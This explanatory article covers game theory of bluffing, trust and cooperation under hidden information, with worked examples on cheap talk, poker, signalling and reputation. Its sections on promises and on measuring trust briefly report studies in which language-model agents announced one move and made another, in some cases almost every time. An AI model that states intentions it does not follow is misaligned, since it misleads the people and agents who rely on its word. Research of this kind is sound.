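# How bluffing erodes trust and ends cooperation in games with hidden information

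## What bluffing, trust and cooperation mean in games with hidden information

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make choices and each person's result depends on what the others choose. In a game with hidden information, at least one player knows something that matters to the others but that they can't see, such as a card, a cost, a motive or an intended move. Poker, job interviews, price-fixing cartels and arms treaties are all examples. A player who knows more than the others can often gain by misrepresenting it. Sometimes everyone expects this and play continues as before, but sometimes it destroys the trust that the players need to cooperate, and they stop cooperating.

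### Two partners and a job

Suppose Ana and Ben run a workshop together. Ana deals with the clients, so only she knows whether a new job is big or small. Ben has to decide whether to give up his weekend for it. If he works and the job is big, each partner gains $200. If he works and the job is small, he loses $200 worth of his time, while Ana still gains $100 because he has saved her some hours. If he stays at home, they both get nothing. Both partners know that four jobs in ten are big.

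Ana and Ben are the players, and the dollar amounts are their payoffs. The size of the job is Ana's private information. Ben has only a belief about it, expressed as a probability that starts at 40%. Before he decides, Ana tells him either that the job is big or that it is small. Her message is cheap talk, meaning that it costs her nothing, it doesn't commit her to anything, and Ben can't check it at the time.

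How far should he believe her? That depends on how often she would say "big" about a small job, and Bayes' rule turns the one into the other:

P(big, given that Ana says "big") = P(Ana says "big", given a big job) × P(big) ÷ P(Ana says "big")

The last term covers every way Ben could hear the word, true or false. Suppose Ana says "big" about every big job and about half of the small ones. Ben then hears a true "big" 40% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. His trust in the message is his belief, after hearing it, that the job is big, which is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 57%. He stands to gain $200 if she is right and lose $200 if she is wrong, so he works whenever his trust is above 50%. At 57% he works, including on the small jobs she calls big. If she overstates more than two thirds of the small jobs, his trust drops below 50% and he stays at home even when the job is big, so they both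 miss out on the $200.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When players have private information, their beliefs must also follow from those strategies. If Ana and Ben deal with each other only once (a one-shot game), honesty is not an equilibrium. If Ben trusted Ana, she would have a reason to call every small job big. He would then learn nothing from the word "big" and would stay at home. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a job applicant who similarly wants the demanding position whatever her ability, and they find that an employer cannot learn her ability from what she says. They call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it exactly when it is true. Ana's "big" is not self-signaling, because she wants Ben to believe it even when the job is small. They add that vague messages can remain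 credible when the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little.

Repeating the game changes Ana's incentives. Suppose Ben learns the true size of each job after the weekend and never believes Ana again after one false claim. A lie then earns her $100 today but costs her all later income from his trust, which averages $80 per job (a 40% chance of $200). The weight she gives that loss depends on her discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she values the next round relative to this one. The later rounds are together worth 80 × δ ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds $100 when δ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Ana therefore tells the truth if she is patient enough, but she may lie if she expects the partnership to end soon.

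So far Ben has known what sort of partner he has, but usually he would not. A player's type is her private characteristics, such as whether she is honest by nature or ready to lie for gain. If Ben thinks Ana is equally likely to be someone who never overstates or someone who always does, his trust in her claim is the same 57% as before. But now he learns from a single exposed overstatement that she is the type who always overstates, and his trust in her next claim falls to 40%. Her reputation is what he believes about her type, given her past behaviour.

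### Lies, deception and bluffs

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. To identify one, an observer needs to know the accepted meaning of the words and what the speaker believes, but nothing about the listener. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener with a belief further from the truth than some other message would have.

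A lie doesn't always deceive. If Ana adds a fifth to every estimate and Ben knows it, he can subtract the extra amount and get the right figure. Sobel's examples of this "puffery" are sellers' inflated claims and overgenerous letters of recommendation. Ana can also deceive Ben without lying, by truthfully remarking that this client's last job was enormous and letting him draw the wrong conclusion, which is called "paltering".

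A listener who ignores all messages cannot be deceived. If Ben's belief stays at 40% whatever Ana says, it may well be wrong, but no message from her can make it more or less accurate. In the workshop, this total distrust also makes the partners lose every big job.

A listener can be deceived without making a mistake. When Ana overstates half of the small jobs, Ben believes there is a 57% chance that a job she calls "big" really is big, which is exactly right on average. But when she says "big" about a small job, he gives the truth a probability of only 43%, whereas he would have given it 100% if she had been honest. She has deceived him, even though he knew she sometimes would. Sobel points out that such a listener may have no better option, because ignoring the speaker altogether can leave him worse off than being fooled occasionally.

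A bluff is a message or move that misrepresents a player's private information or intentions in order to change what others do. The standard example is a large bet on a poor poker hand, which isn't a lie because a bet makes no statement. Sobel defines a bluff more narrowly, as something that deceives and that the player would not have done if the other side had known the truth. Messages that don't directly affect payoffs never meet the second condition in equilibrium, because if Ben already knew the size of the job, he would ignore Ana's message, and it would not matter to her what she said.

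The condition matters again once lying carries a risk. Sobel discusses a game by Kristof Madarász in which the listener can pay to audit a claim and a liar who fails the audit pays a penalty. In equilibrium, the speaker is honest about good news and sometimes overstates bad news, while the listener audits only when the audit costs him little. The overstatement is a lie, a deception and a bluff. It is also damaging in Sobel's sense, because the listener would have been better off with the truth.

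### Facts, motives and intentions

The size of Ana's job is a hidden fact, settled before she speaks. Her honesty or dishonesty is a hidden motive. Now suppose Ben promises on Thursday to come in on Saturday. If he is hiding anything, it is an intention, which he can still change after he has spoken.

According to Farrell and Rabin, a listener can test a claim about a fact by asking whether the speaker would want her to believe it if it were true, and whether he would want that if it were false. With a promise, she also needs to ask whether he will want to keep it if he thinks she believes him. If he will, the promise is self-committing. For example, "I'm off to Eatery 2" is self-committing when the speaker wants company at dinner, because a friend who believes him will go there, so he will want to go too.

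Sobel uses an example from Vincent Crawford's work to show how differently promises and facts can behave. One player announces a move before a game in which each side's gain is the other's loss. In the ordinary equilibrium, the listener ignores the announcement, so the speaker may lie but does not deceive. If some speakers always keep their word and some listeners always take announcements literally, the announcement becomes evidence about the speaker's type, and lies begin to deceive. So a theorem about hidden cards need not hold for promises, and an experiment on promises may be weak evidence about hidden cards.

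*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested whether language models stick to announcements that the researchers had assigned to them. An action that differs from the public announcement counts as a broken announcement, but it is hard to call this a lie when the model did not write the words. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model write a private plan, then an announcement, then an action. Comparing the plan with the announcement shows whether the plan already contained the deviation, though a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the choice. The players in both experiments knew all the payoffs, so the results apply to hidden intentions but not to hidden facts.

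### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A player cooperates by choosing the action that is better for the group when another action would give that player a higher payoff in that round or would be safer. The higher-payoff alternative and the safer alternative arise in different games. The payoffs below are from Farrell and Rabin and are shown for one player; the other player's are symmetric.

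| Game and own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: high effort (cooperate) | 7 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: low effort | 8 | 6 |
| Stag hunt: hunt stag (cooperate) | 9 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: hunt rabbits | 8 | 7 |

If p is the player's trust that the partner will cooperate, expressed as a probability, then high effort in the prisoner's dilemma earns 5 + 2p points on average and low effort earns 6 + 2p. Low effort is better by one point at every level of trust. In a single round between players who care only about these payoffs, losing trust cannot end cooperation, because they would choose low effort even if they trusted their partner completely.

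In one version of the stag hunt, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 9p and hunting rabbits 7 + p, where p is the probability that the other hunter goes after the stag. Hunting stag is therefore worth it only if p is above 7/8. A hunter who is 80% sure of her partner does better to hunt rabbits, so doubt alone can prevent cooperation even when both would prefer the stag and neither has lied. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) uses payoffs that require less trust (4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for hunting stag alone), but a player who thinks the odds are fifty-fifty should still take the hare. Skyrms writes that rational players can reach the better outcome, but "they need a measure of trust to do so".

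Game theorists have long disagreed about whether talk can supply that trust. Robert Aumann argued that it cannot, because each hunter wants the other to go for the stag whatever she plans to do herself (8 is better than 7), so her promise to hunt stag conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would still help. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested it on students in Barcelona, with one player in each pair marking an intended move on a slip of paper. In the stag hunt, the pairs reached the best outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same kind of slip, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative.

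Charness also had some stag-hunt senders fix their move before writing the message, so the message described a choice already made. Results then came much closer to those without any messages. Talk does not always succeed in the stag hunt, either. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found agreements fragile when each player prefers the other to cooperate regardless of their own move, as Aumann had said. By Charness's account, their players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time. The trust required was 7/8, as in one of Charness's versions, so the degree of risk does not explain the difference in results. One difference between the experiments is that both players sent messages in Clark, Kay and Sefton's.

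Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, the payoffs in each round are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector and 1 for the victim. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, which acts as a discount factor. Players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until the other player defects and always defecting after that. Two trigger players expect a total of 7.5 each, and two players who always defect expect 5 each. When the strategies meet, the defector expects 7 and the trigger player 4. With these stag hunt payoffs, a player does at least as well by starting with cooperation if they think there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will do the same. Below that, defecting is better, so doubt ends cooperation here too.

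### How to measure trust

We can't observe a player's p directly, so the simplest substitute is to ask. Shi and colleagues had every model score every other model from 1 to 5 after each round, and surveys have long asked people whether most others can be trusted.

In the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, a first player receives $10 and may send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger may return any part of the tripled sum. If both players were purely selfish, the stranger would return nothing, so the first player would send nothing. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and on average they sent $5.16 and got back about 50 cents less than that.

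The amount sent depends on more than p. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews an experiment by James Cox in which first players sent $5.97 in the ordinary game and $3.63 when the recipient could not return anything, which suggests that much of the sending is generosity. It also describes evidence that people demand better odds when the risk is betrayal by a person rather than bad luck in a lottery, which lowers the amount sent. In *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), 7,236 people in six countries played the game and sent 60% of their money on average. The amount they gave away in a separate task with no possible return predicted their sending better than the return they expected did. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications and found that the amount sent also varied with whether the experimenter paid everyone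 or only some at random, and whether the partner was simulated.

A third measure is how far a player's action follows another's message. Shi and colleagues call their version announcement compliance. Whether compliance indicates trust depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, a selfish hunter who joins the stag hunt because of a promise has shown trust of at least 7/8. But if a player answers a promise of high effort with low effort, her choice reveals nothing about her trust, because low effort is her best reply even if she believes the promise.

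*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that social scientists have reached diverging conclusions about whether measures of trust agree. Kovacs and colleagues found that survey answers and money sent are correlated, but other studies differ. A fall in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a fall in another.

### From deception to the end of cooperation

In the usual account of how bluffing does harm, one player deceives another, who detects or suspects the deception. That lowers trust, which ends cooperation.

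A bluff may not erode trust, because some lies are deniable, which means no later observation can expose them with certainty. If Ben never sees the client's invoice and only notices that the weekend paid badly, he cannot tell whether Ana overstated the job or he was just unlucky. Monitoring (what players learn after a round about what the others did) is then imperfect, so Ana may lie for years unnoticed, or lose Ben's trust without having lied.

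Detecting a bluff does not always lower trust, either. Ben may have already expected Ana to exaggerate, as a poker player expects bluffs. He may also blame the exaggeration on a bad month and think no worse of Ana's type. Even if he distrusts her estimates, he may still trust her promises.

Whether a loss of trust ends cooperation depends on the game. In Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, players keep hunting together when trust falls from 99% to 90%, but stop when it falls to 85%. In the one-shot dilemma, selfish players would not cooperate anyway, and generous ones may cooperate without trust. Players can even cooperate almost fully while breaking their word. Shi and colleagues had groups of five identical models play a game in which diners split the bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, by announcing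 the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 of the 3.00 points available under full cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs almost as often, but ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00.

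## Theory: why bluffing can be part of rational play

Game theorists first explained bluffing by studying poker. Émile Borel analysed a simplified form of the game in a 1938 book, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed another in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and Harold Kuhn solved a three-card version in 1950. In all three versions, the best strategy includes some bluffing, even against an opponent who knows exactly how often the player bluffs.

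### How often to bluff

Suppose Ana and Ben are playing cards for a pot of P dollars, with one bet left to make. Ana's hand is either certain to win or certain to lose, and only she knows which. She can check, which ends the game and gives the pot to the better hand, or she can bet B dollars. If she bets, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in B dollars himself, and then the better hand takes everything. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, describes this game as a fair model of the last round of five-card stud, when a single hidden card often decides who wins.

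Ana should always bet a winning hand, since betting it can't cost her anything. The harder decision is how often to bet a losing one. Let β be the share of her bets that are bluffs. If Ben calls, he wins the pot and her bet (P + B) when she is bluffing, and he loses his own B when she isn't. On average, calling earns him

β(P + B) − (1 − β)B

Folding earns Ben nothing, so he is indifferent between calling and folding when his expected gain from calling is zero, which happens at β = B/(P + 2B). He should fold to every bet if Ana bluffs less than that and call every bet if she bluffs more.

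Now let c be the probability that Ben calls. With a losing hand, Ana gets nothing by checking, while a bluff wins P when he folds and costs her B when he calls. She is indifferent when (1 − c)P = cB, or c = P/(P + B). If he calls less often than that, she should bluff with every losing hand, and if he calls more often, she should never bluff.

In equilibrium, then, both randomise. With $1 in the pot and a $1 bet, one third of Ana's bets are bluffs and Ben calls half of her bets. If half of her hands are winners, she bets all of those and half of the losers. When she bets half the pot, a quarter of her bets should be bluffs and Ben should call two thirds of them. When she bets twice the pot, two fifths of her bets should be bluffs and Ben should call one third of them.

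Never bluffing is a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben each put 50 cents into that $1 pot and half of Ana's hands win. If she never bluffs, Ben folds whenever she bets, so she takes the pot half of the time and breaks even. If she bluffs with every losing hand, Ben calls every bet and she breaks even again. With the equilibrium mixture, she makes 25 cents per hand on average, whatever Ben does. If he folds to every bet, she wins some pots with losing hands, and if he calls every bet, he pays an extra dollar each time she has a winner.

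Ferguson and Ferguson show, however, that if at least two thirds of all hands are winning hands, at these stakes, Ana can bet every time and Ben should always fold. When two rounds of betting remain, each bet equals the pot, and winning hands are not too common, a bluffer whose first bet is called should bet again with only two fifths of the losing hands she bluffed with.

### Kuhn's three cards and von Neumann's worst hands

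Only one player has hidden information in the game above, which Ferguson and Ferguson call Basic Endgame. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* describes a game in which both players do. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in one unit and draws a card, and either may then bet one more unit. A player with the 3 should always call a bet and a player with the 1 never should, so the decision whether to call is difficult only for a player with the 2.

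If the first player passes, the second should bet every time with the 3 and one third of the time with the 1. When the first player holds the 2, a quarter of those bets are bluffs, as B/(P + 2B) gives for a pot of two units and a bet of one. The first player may pass with the 3 as often as he likes, hoping to call a bet later, but he must bet the 1 exactly one third as often as the 3. Even if he plays perfectly, he loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per game, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first.

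Bluffing also depends on the stakes in Kuhn's game. If the players bet two units instead of one, neither needs to bluff. A bluff with the 1 would win the two-unit pot if the opponent folded a 2 but lose two units if the opponent called with the 3, so at best it would break even.

In von Neumann's model, each player receives a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the higher number wins. Ferguson and Ferguson give a short derivation of his solution in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. If each player puts in one unit and the bet is two units, the first player should bet with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with the rest, so a third of the bets are again bluffs. The second player should call with hands above 5/9.

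When players can check, it is better to bluff with the very worst hands than with mediocre ones. A mediocre hand has some chance of winning if the player checks, and a bluff gives up that chance, but a terrible hand has almost nothing to lose. In Borel's version, a player who doesn't bet must fold, so a mediocre hand has no such chance. There it is better to bluff with the best of the weak hands, because they sometimes win when an opponent calls too loosely.

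In von Neumann's model, a player's hand determines whether she bluffs, so she doesn't randomise. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, shows that this depends on allowing only one size of bet. In the solution he proposes for games with many bet sizes, players with low hands bluff at random.

### Why an expected bluff betrays no trust

When Ana bets $1 into the $1 pot, Ben thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she has a winning hand, and on average he is right. If he calls and she shows a losing hand, he loses money but learns nothing new about how she plays, so his trust in her next bet is still two thirds. But in the workshop, a single exposed overstatement could cut his trust from 57% to 40%, because he didn't know what type of partner he had.

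Each bluff does still deceive him in Sobel's sense, because a check would have told him the truth.

When Ana has a winning hand, she wants Ben to doubt her, because she earns the extra dollar only if he calls. Her bluffs give him a reason to call. A player with a reputation for bluffing will steal fewer pots but win more with her good hands. Some loss of trust can therefore be useful to Ana in this game, whereas in the workshop she would always rather be believed.

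Two-player poker also involves no cooperation that a bluff could end, because it is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. If Ben had underestimated how often Ana bluffs, an exposed bluff might lead him to call more often. Money would then move from one of them to the other, but they would lose no joint benefit. Computer programs that learn poker by playing against themselves also learn to bluff, for the same strategic reasons.

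Poker players have to trust one another to follow the rules. Ferguson and Ferguson mention a California casino where somebody read the cards through a hole in the ceiling and passed the information to a player. Unlike losing to a bluff, discovering this cheating would be a good reason to leave the table.

### When weak types copy a costly signal

Outside poker, people often benefit from being believed. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence analysed job applicants who know their own ability but face employers who don't. An applicant's education can reveal her ability even if it teaches her nothing useful, as long as it takes less effort for able people than for others. Education is then a costly signal, meaning an act that is harder for some types of people than for others.

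Suppose half of all applicants are able and would produce $100 a day for an employer, and the other half would produce nothing. Employers compete for workers, so they pay what they expect an applicant to produce. A certificate costs an able applicant the equivalent of $30 a day. What happens depends on how much it costs a weak one:

| Daily cost to a weak applicant | Weak applicants who get the certificate | Wage with the certificate | Able applicant's wage minus cost |
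|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | none | $100 | $70 |
| $80 | 25% | $80 | $50 |
| $40 | all | $50 | $20 |

At $120, the certificate isn't worth its cost to weak applicants, so only able ones get it. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently and the employer learns each applicant's type. If the certificate costs $40, everybody gets it and the employer learns nothing from it. This outcome, in which all types act alike, is called a pooling equilibrium.

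At $80, the equilibrium is partly pooling. If no weak applicants had the certificate, it would bring a wage of $100, so some of them would get it. As they do, the wage falls until it reaches $80, where a weak applicant no longer gains by getting the certificate. At that point, a quarter of the weak applicants have the certificate and four in five of its holders are able. Ana's poker game has the same structure, in which a player with a strong hand always bets and a player with a weak hand sometimes does.

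But bluffing affects the strong type differently in the two games. In poker, a player who bluffs will later hold good cards, and she then benefits from the doubt her bluffs created. In the job market, weak applicants' bluffs create doubt about able applicants instead. Able applicants lose $20 a day when a quarter of the weak ones imitate them, and $50 when all of them do. If the certificate didn't exist, everyone would earn $50 a day, so able applicants gain nothing from it in the first case and are $30 worse off in the second. They still can't stop buying it, because employers would assume that an applicant without one is weak.

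Even the separating equilibrium is wasteful, because able applicants spend $30 a day to prove an ability that employers can't see. Sobel calls such behaviour a charade, meaning an action that a player would not take if the other side knew the truth. It deceives nobody, but able applicants have to do it because others might bluff.

Other outcomes are possible. If employers ignore the certificate, for example, nobody has a reason to get one, and everyone earns $50. Which equilibrium occurs depends partly on what employers expect.

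### Cheap talk between people who want different things

Cheap talk can't separate types in this way, but it can still be informative if the speaker and listener want roughly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that the speaker in equilibrium reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a project leader knows how much of a $100,000 fund her project needs, and every amount is equally likely. She sends a report to a finance director, who decides how much to give her. He wants to give exactly what the project needs, but she always wants $10,000 more. We measure all amounts as shares of the fund and write t for the true need, y for the grant and b for the leader's bias, which is 0.1 here. The director's loss is (y − t)² and hers is (y − t − b)², so large errors hurt both much more than small ones.

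She can't simply report t. If the director believed exact figures, she would add $10,000 to each one, and he would have to stop believing them. But suppose she says only whether the need is below or above some dividing point x. After "below", the director's best guess is the middle of the lower range, x/2. After "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. For neither answer to tempt her when the need is exactly x, her ideal grant, x + b, must lie halfway between the two grants:

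x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3. The leader says either "less than $30,000" or "more than $30,000", and the director gives her $15,000 or $65,000. If the project needs $29,000, she would like $39,000. The smaller grant is $24,000 below that and the larger one is $26,000 above it, so she truthfully says "less than $30,000". If the project needs $31,000, she prefers the larger grant, so she truthfully says "more than $30,000".

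If she uses more ranges, the same calculation shows that each must be 4b longer than the one below it. The lowest of N ranges therefore has positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At most two ranges fit when b = 0.1, and at most seven when b = 0.01. When b is 1/4 or more, even two are impossible, so her messages convey nothing. In a 2021 corrigendum, Kono and Kandori corrected errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem itself.

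The ranges also get wider towards the top, so the leader can be more precise about small needs than about large ones. This makes sense because she would like to exaggerate her needs, so a claim to need little is less suspicious.

She and the director are both worse off because he can't take her at her word. With b = 0.1, her average loss would be 0.010 if he always knew the exact need. It is 0.041 when she can use two messages and 0.093 when he ignores her. Before learning what the project needs, she would gladly commit to complete honesty if she could. Once she knows the figure, she would want to break that commitment.

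The director can have good reason to stop listening to the leader even if every report she ever wrote was true. Suppose the company starts paying her a bonus that depends on the size of her project, and her bias rises from $10,000 to $25,000. If the director knows about the bonus, he should stop listening to her immediately. A researcher who saw only his behaviour might conclude that she had deceived him, but he may think as well of her character as he did before and be responding only to the change in her interests.

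Counting false statements wouldn't resolve this either. Sobel points out that every equilibrium of this model can occur with truthful but vague messages, and every informative equilibrium can also occur with dishonest ones. For example, the leader could write "$100,000" whenever she needs more than $30,000 and "$20,000" whenever she needs less. Nearly all of her reports would be false, but a director who knew the code would make the same grants as if they were truthful but vague.

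People with identical interests can trust each other, but a lack of trust can also sustain itself between them. The leader has no reason to put information in her reports if the director never reads them, and he has no reason to read them if they contain no information. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

### Listeners who believe too much

The examples so far assume that every listener knows how often each type of speaker misleads. Ben knows how often Ana bluffs, and the finance director knows the leader's bias. Crawford has long objected that real people often don't have such accurate beliefs. He accepts that they may learn to play an equilibrium by repeating the same game many times, so the assumption is more reasonable for regular poker players than for people in a new situation.

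Crawford's main example in *Deceived while Rational?* (2019) is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. He treats it as a simple game and admits that the real history was much more complicated. The Allies could land at Calais or Normandy, and Calais was the more valuable target if undefended. They placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would attack Calais. The two sides had opposite interests, and fake tanks cost little, so in equilibrium the Germans should have ignored the display. Instead they put too many of their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

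Crawford compares this with an episode in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and misleads him by lighting campfires that show where the ambush really is. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick, takes that road, and is caught.

To explain both cases, Crawford assumes that people start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a few steps beyond it. The simplest listener believes what he hears, so a sender who expects such a listener lies. A more suspicious listener expects the lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests, so a sender who expects this suspicion tells the truth. Each player responds sensibly to the opponent he imagines but is wrong about how the real opponent reasons.

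In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) mixes simple players with sophisticated ones, who know how common each way of thinking is. If sophisticated players are common on both sides, messages have no effect on the outcome. If they are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses whichever message fools the most common kind of listener. He may also beat a sophisticated listener, because she can't tell him apart from the more numerous simple senders and her best strategy is to play against them. The model also fits the Allies' choice of the less valuable landing site, because it has no sensible equilibrium in which a sophisticated sender tries for the more valuable one.

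Crawford's lecture also describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) that tested a problem close to the finance director's. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by choosing the number the sender had seen, while the sender did best if the receiver chose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the version. When the difference was 0, their interests were the same, and senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as the theory predicts.

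When the difference was 2, Crawford and Sobel's theory predicted that the receiver would ignore every message and choose 3. Senders did exaggerate, but their reports still rose with the true number, and receivers followed them more than the theory predicted. In Crawford's account, a simple sender adds 2 to the truth. A receiver who expects that subtracts 2, a sender who expects the subtraction adds 4, and so on up to the limits of the scale. Because all of these strategies start from the truth, the messages still carry some information. The theory correctly predicted that receivers' choices would follow the true number less closely as the conflict of interest grew.

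People can be gullible even when nobody sends a message. In a betting game that Crawford takes from Brocas and colleagues (2014), two players had different partial information about which of three outcomes had occurred, and a bet took effect only if both accepted it. A player who thought through why the other might accept should have refused. In equilibrium, therefore, nobody would bet, but half of the subjects did.

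People like these learn something new about the bluffer when a bluff is exposed. An investor who has taken a broker's inflated forecasts literally has been trusting him too much, and when she finds out, she has good reason to trust his next forecast less. Ben loses a dollar when he calls and finds a winning hand, but he has no reason to change his opinion of Ana's play, because it was already correct.

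## Theory: how a liar builds and spends a reputation

If a listener can check old claims, even a liar has a reason to tell the truth for a while. During the Second World War, German counterintelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in Western Europe, and kept sending messages to Moscow on their transmitters. Many of the messages were accurate, and some were important. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, suggest that the Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a false report could do the most damage. The scheme didn't quite succeed, because the network's leader, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate after his arrest and warned Moscow.

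### Friends and enemies

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives he doesn't know. The sender may be a friend, who wants him to decide well, or an enemy, who wants him to decide badly. She can earn his trust only by building up a record of accurate and useful information, because an enemy would also claim to be a friend.

An enemy can build the same record. She gains by telling the truth as long as being believed later is worth more to her than a lie now, and after that she gains more by lying. The listener has good reason to trust the sender, because the early reports are true and the sender may really be a friend. Sobel used the theory to explain why people keep up long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

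### A two-round example

Suppose a spymaster receives one report in each of two rounds from an agent who is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. In each round, an attack is coming in the north (s = 1) or the south (s = 0), with equal chances. The agent knows which and reports north or south. The spymaster sends a share a of his troops north, then sees where the attack came.

The first round has weight 1 and the second has weight x. A friend always tells the truth. In a round of weight x, the receiver earns x(1 − (a − s)²) and an enemy earns x(a − s)², so whatever one gains the other loses. Ettinger and Jehiel tested a twenty-round version of this game on people.

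With these payoffs, the spymaster does best by dividing his troops in proportion to his beliefs. If he thinks a report has an 80% chance of being true, he should put 80% of his troops where it says, so the share he sends there measures his trust.

The solution starts from the second round. If the agent lied in the first round, he knows she is an enemy. He then ignores her second report and splits his troops evenly, which earns her x/4. He can't gain by doing the opposite of what she says, because she would then start telling the truth.

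An enemy whose first report was true has no further use for her reputation, so she lies in round two. Let p be the probability that an enemy lies in round one. By Bayes' rule, after a true first report the spymaster believes she is a friend with probability 1/(2 − p). He sends that share of his troops to the location given in her second report, and if she is an enemy, she earns x/(2 − p)².

In round one, the chance that he hears a lie is p/2, so he puts 1 − p/2 of his troops where she says. A lie earns an enemy (1 − p/2)² in that round and the truth earns her (p/2)². She is willing to do either if the totals over both rounds are equal:

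(1 − p/2)² + x/4 = (p/2)² + x/(2 − p)²

The difference between the two first-round payoffs is 1 − p, which leaves

1 − p = x[1/(2 − p)² − 1/4]

The left side is what an enemy gives up now by telling the truth, and the right side is what she gains from it later. With x = 5 and p = 0.37, the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 5 × (0.376 − 0.25), also 0.63. With x = 1 and p = 0.68, both sides are 0.32.

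An enemy spy has to randomise between lying and telling the truth in round one. If enemies never lied in that round, a true report would earn her no extra trust, so she might as well lie. If they always lied, a single true report would fully convince the spymaster that she was loyal, so she would want to send one.

| Weight of round two | Enemy lies in round one | Trust in the first report | Trust in the second, after a true first report |
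|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 66% | 76% |
| 5 | 37% | 82% | 61% |
| 10 | 25% | 88% | 57% |

The last column is also the spymaster's belief that the agent is a friend, since only friends still tell the truth in round two. When round two has weight 5, a true first report raises this belief from 50% to 61%, but his trust in what she says drops from 82% to 61%. He should rely on her less than before, even though her reputation has improved, because an enemy who was waiting for the important round would lie now.

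An enemy benefits from the spymaster's uncertainty about her. At weight 5 she earns 1.91 points on average, compared with 1.5 if he knew she was an enemy. Listening to a possible enemy also helps the spymaster slightly, since he earns 4.65 of the 6 available points on average and would earn 4.5 if he ignored every report. A friend can't do much about this, because the spymaster moves only 61% of the troops in response to her true warning in the round that matters.

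### Why trust falls faster than it rises

The spymaster's belief is easiest to follow as odds, the probability that the agent is a friend divided by the probability that the agent is an enemy. Each report multiplies the odds by the chance that a friend would have sent it, divided by the chance that an enemy would have. At weight 5, an enemy tells the truth in round one 63% of the time, so a true report multiplies the odds by 1/0.63, or about 1.6. A friend never lies, so a lie multiplies the odds by zero, and no later report can raise them again.

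In a longer game in which enemies lied half the time, four true reports in a row would raise the belief that the sender is not an enemy from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. Further true reports would raise it more, but never to 100%.

A calculating listener reacts much more strongly to a single lie than to a single truth, even without anger or hurt feelings. The belief he expects to hold after a report must, on average, equal his current belief, so true reports, which he expects more often, must each move it less than a lie does. At weight 5, he expects a true report 82% of the time, which would raise his belief by 11 points, and a lie 18% of the time, which would lower it by 50.

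This pattern depends on how often enemies lie. If they lied 90% of the time, one true report would raise the belief from 50% to 91%, and trust would rise nearly as fast as it falls.

### A small doubt in a long game

Three years before Sobel's paper, two pairs of economists had shown that a small doubt about someone's type can have a large effect in a long game. They were trying to solve a puzzle that Reinhard Selten had published in 1978. A chain store faces a series of possible rivals, one in each town. A price war would hurt a rival but would cost the chain more than sharing the market. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. A price war in the second-last town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

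David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) added a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. This gives an ordinary chain a reason to fight early, so that rivals will take it for the aggressive type. The rivals then stay out until the last few towns.

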